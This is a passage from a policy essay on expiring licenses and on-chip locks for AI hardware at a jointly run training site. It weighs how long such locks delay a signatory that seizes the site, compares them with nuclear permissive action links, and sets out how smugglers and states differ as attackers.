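A perfect lock would stop the site two days later, but by then the host would already have the model it seized the site for. The lock would only prevent the host from training the next model there.

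The signers could reduce this risk by giving the chips a smaller allowance near the end of a sensitive run. If the chips never had more than two days left during the last week, the host in this example would have to stop three days before the run finished. But an almost finished model may already be nearly as capable as a finished one, and the host could complete the training on other chips. The smaller allowance would also give an honest site only two days to repair a broken connection, at the stage of the run when an interruption would be most annoying.

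### What others can do with the time

The main reason to delay the host is to give outside parties time to negotiate, impose sanctions, cut off electricity or spare parts, or try to retake the site. Assuming that nobody interrupts the host removes that reason.

Suppose a response to the host going offline takes effect after 30 days. Without licenses, the host computes for all 30 days. If it has a seven-day reserve of licenses and needs 60 days to remove the license check, it computes for only seven. The licenses then prevent 23 days of computing, or about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly four times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If removal takes only three days, the host computes for all 30 days with or without licenses.

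An expiring license is less useful when the response takes longer than removing the lock. If the response takes 90 days and all the chips are running again on day 60, the host computes for seven days before the halt and 30 days after it. The license prevents 53 days of work, and it would prevent no more if the response took longer. The outside parties should therefore plan a response they can complete within the removal time, which they may know only roughly.

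A halt also improves the outside parties' bargaining position. While the chips are idle, they can offer the host something it needs, because two signatures would restart the site within hours. Without a license check, they could offer only to lift a penalty. The offer is worth much less if the host's engineers expect to bypass the check next week, and the host might then use the negotiations to gain time.

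Outside parties might be able to tell from a distance whether the chips were still disabled. If a seized site cooled down when its reserve of licenses ran out and warmed up again two months later, the host had probably found a way to run the chips. The host could hide this by running only a few chips at a time.

Some hosts may be too powerful for anyone to interrupt. If the host has nuclear weapons, outside parties may decide that even a large training run does not justify a confrontation. The delay would then have to be valuable even if no one used it to intervene.

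### When a delay is long enough

A delay can be valuable even if nobody responds to it, as long as other developers keep advancing. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If that continued, the largest training runs would grow almost 13-fold during a 22-month halt. The host would get back the same chips, but relative to the largest runs elsewhere, they would be about one thirteenth as powerful as before. During a 53-day halt, the largest runs would grow by only about a fifth.

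Even the shorter halt could matter if the host had seized the site to exploit a narrow lead. If its model were 60 days ahead of rival models, the host would lose most of that lead during 53 idle days, though it would lose less if its researchers could keep working on other chips.

This reasoning depends on the rivals continuing to expand. If the agreement held everyone else's computing power constant, the host's chips would be as powerful relative to the others' after 22 months as on day 0. An agreement meant to slow AI everywhere would therefore benefit less from the chips' aging than one between parties that keep racing. The other parties could abandon their own limits after a seizure, but that would defeat the agreement's purpose.

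Better training methods could also partly make up for the lost time. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given result every year, and the host learns how, then after 22 months the site could do what would have taken about 3.6 times as many chips on day 0. The host would still be behind rivals with the same methods and newer chips. But if the outside parties feared that the host would develop a particular dangerous ability, the site would have become a greater threat while it sat idle.

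Saying that expiring licenses only delay the host is misleading if the halt outlasts the chips' usefulness or the host's lead, because waiting will not recover what the host has lost. The description is fair if the halt lasts a few weeks, nobody takes advantage of it, and the site's chips remain useful for years.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar problem when it stationed nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them for use by its allies' forces. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that American officials worried about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" as well as about a deranged individual firing one. President John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further deployments to NATO countries in Europe until there were plans to fit the weapons with permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon from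 working until someone enters the right code.

Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, for American and allied forces alike, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four possible aims, each harder to achieve than the one before:

- protecting the weapons from a psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
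- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
- making sure that nobody could use a weapon after an organized group or a foreign power had seized it by force

The last aim is closest to the running case. Wiesner wrote that the United States could not fully achieve it without further development to ensure that a weapon would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He believed that the available locks would still protect against individuals and deter the forces holding the weapons from using them without permission. He treated the choice of which weapons to equip as a question of policy, but whatever the decision, he recommended research on more advanced locks, including self-destruct mechanisms.

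By 1996, the US Defense Department listed the locks on nuclear weapons separately from the features that disable them. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a department manual, states that permissive action links, the locks, "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts" from causing a nuclear explosion. It also lists command disablement, which disables critical parts of the warhead when someone activates it, and active protection systems, which may disable them after detecting tampering.

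The coded lock alone was therefore officially meant to delay use of a weapon, while the disabling features were meant to make it unusable. Neither the manual's chapter nor Wiesner's declassified memo says that the lock only had to hold until troops recovered the weapon. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, on nuclear command, control and communications, instead describes locks that hold back the people who possess the weapons until the authorities lift the controls and give them the power to use the weapons.

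The locks did change where commanders were willing to put weapons. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, recounts that American generals first opposed them, partly because they feared the weapons would become less reliable. They accepted the locks because they could then station weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet forces would capture and use them. A license check on AI chips might similarly let three rivals agree to a shared site that none would otherwise accept, even if they expected a determined host to defeat the check eventually.

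Bellovin found that early locks were difficult but possible to bypass, and that the newest type apparently cannot be bypassed. This suggests that a lock can last, but the evidence is weak because Bellovin had no security clearance and says he still knows nothing definite about how the locks work. Outsiders have no test results from which to estimate *T* for a nuclear weapon either.

The comparison between weapons and chips is unreliable, partly because a weapon in storage is already locked. A thief can't use it until the lock is removed. AI chips are usually running, and a host that seizes them can keep using them until their remaining licensed allowance runs out. If removing the lock took five days in both cases, the thief would be delayed by five days, but a host with seven days of allowance left would never have to stop.

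The lock on each chip can be less reliable than the lock on a nuclear weapon, because the site has so many chips. A thief who defeats one weapon's lock might have a usable nuclear weapon, so that lock must hardly ever fail. A host that frees one chip has gained only a hundred-thousandth of the site. The outside parties in the running case could therefore tolerate losing hundreds of chips, provided that freeing one did not make it easy to free the rest.

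Locks on nuclear weapons have been protected by secrecy and custody, which a chip lock would lack. The United States kept the design of its locks secret, and according to Bellovin some early ones carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Rival states would want to examine a chip lock's design before trusting it, so the host would know how it worked. Under the 1996 rules, American custodial units kept the weapons intended for allied forces until they received a valid order to release them. In the running case, the host expels the other parties' staff on day 0, so the chip lock has to hold without guards.

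Bellovin advises computer security engineers to find the one path that every use must take and block it. A bomb has such a path because it must go through a particular sequence to detonate, but a chip's computations can take many routes, so Petrie proposes thousands of small checks. A single well-protected barrier might be easier to build, but breaking it would unlock the whole chip.

### Smugglers and states

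People often disagree about hardware locks because they have different opponents in mind. A smuggler wants to sell working chips, and usually operates in secret and without a government laboratory. A state that has seized a site can use all its specialists, doesn't need to make a profit and may care more about time than money.

An expiring license could ruin a smuggler's business but barely hinder a state, because a holder with more chips spends less per chip on finding a way to unlock them. Suppose the research costs $20 million and each alteration then costs $4,000. A smuggler with 1,000 chips would pay $24,000 to unlock each $30,000 chip, including $20,000 for research. A state with 100,000 chips would pay $4,200 per chip, including $200 for research.

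The smuggler also depends more on speed. Buyers want chips that run now and will keep running, so a halt of even a few months would greatly lower the price. Each idle month reduces the value of the stock, even though nobody interrupts the smuggler's work. The license has this effect even if the outside parties don't know where the chips are, though location reports like those O'Gara and colleagues propose could help investigators trace missing chips to their last buyer.

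The smuggler would benefit if someone else paid for the research. A state that had found a method might share it with friendly companies, or a criminal group might sell it, much as NiceHash distributed software that removed Nvidia's mining limit. If the method were available for a small fee, the smuggler would pay little more than the $4,000 for each alteration. Research that only a state could afford can therefore defeat the protection against smugglers too.

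The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes mechanisms that would resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries" and make possible "genuinely multilateral control" over frontier AI. The running case requires this protection, but the prediction that it would work is hard to support because nobody has published a test of such a mechanism against a state. Petrie and Aarne, who worked on the same family of designs, were more cautious the following year, writing that nation-states could probably defeat today's best enclosures.

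Skeptics point to the lack of working prototypes, which Ansari reports is why Barnett and colleagues rate on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness." That is a good reason not to rely on a lock in an agreement signed next year, but it is weaker evidence about whether a lock designed and tested over several years would hold, or for how long.

Ansari compares three ways to meter a chip's work, which helps in choosing protection to suit the opponent. Adapting the performance counters already on the chip would be cheapest, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile holder. A separate supervising processor in a protective enclosure is easier to harden, but the holder would only have to defeat that one enclosure. Petrie's thousands of blocks have no single point of failure, but they are spread across the chip with no common barrier around them.

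Ansari suggests using the existing counters first for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors where the parties need stronger assurance. Against smuggling, even an imperfect lock could be worthwhile if breaking it costs more than the profit on a chip. At a shared site that one of the signers might seize, the parties should assume that the host will eventually unlock some chips. They would need a tested estimate of how long unlocking takes, a reserve much shorter than that, and a response they could carry out before the chips were running again.
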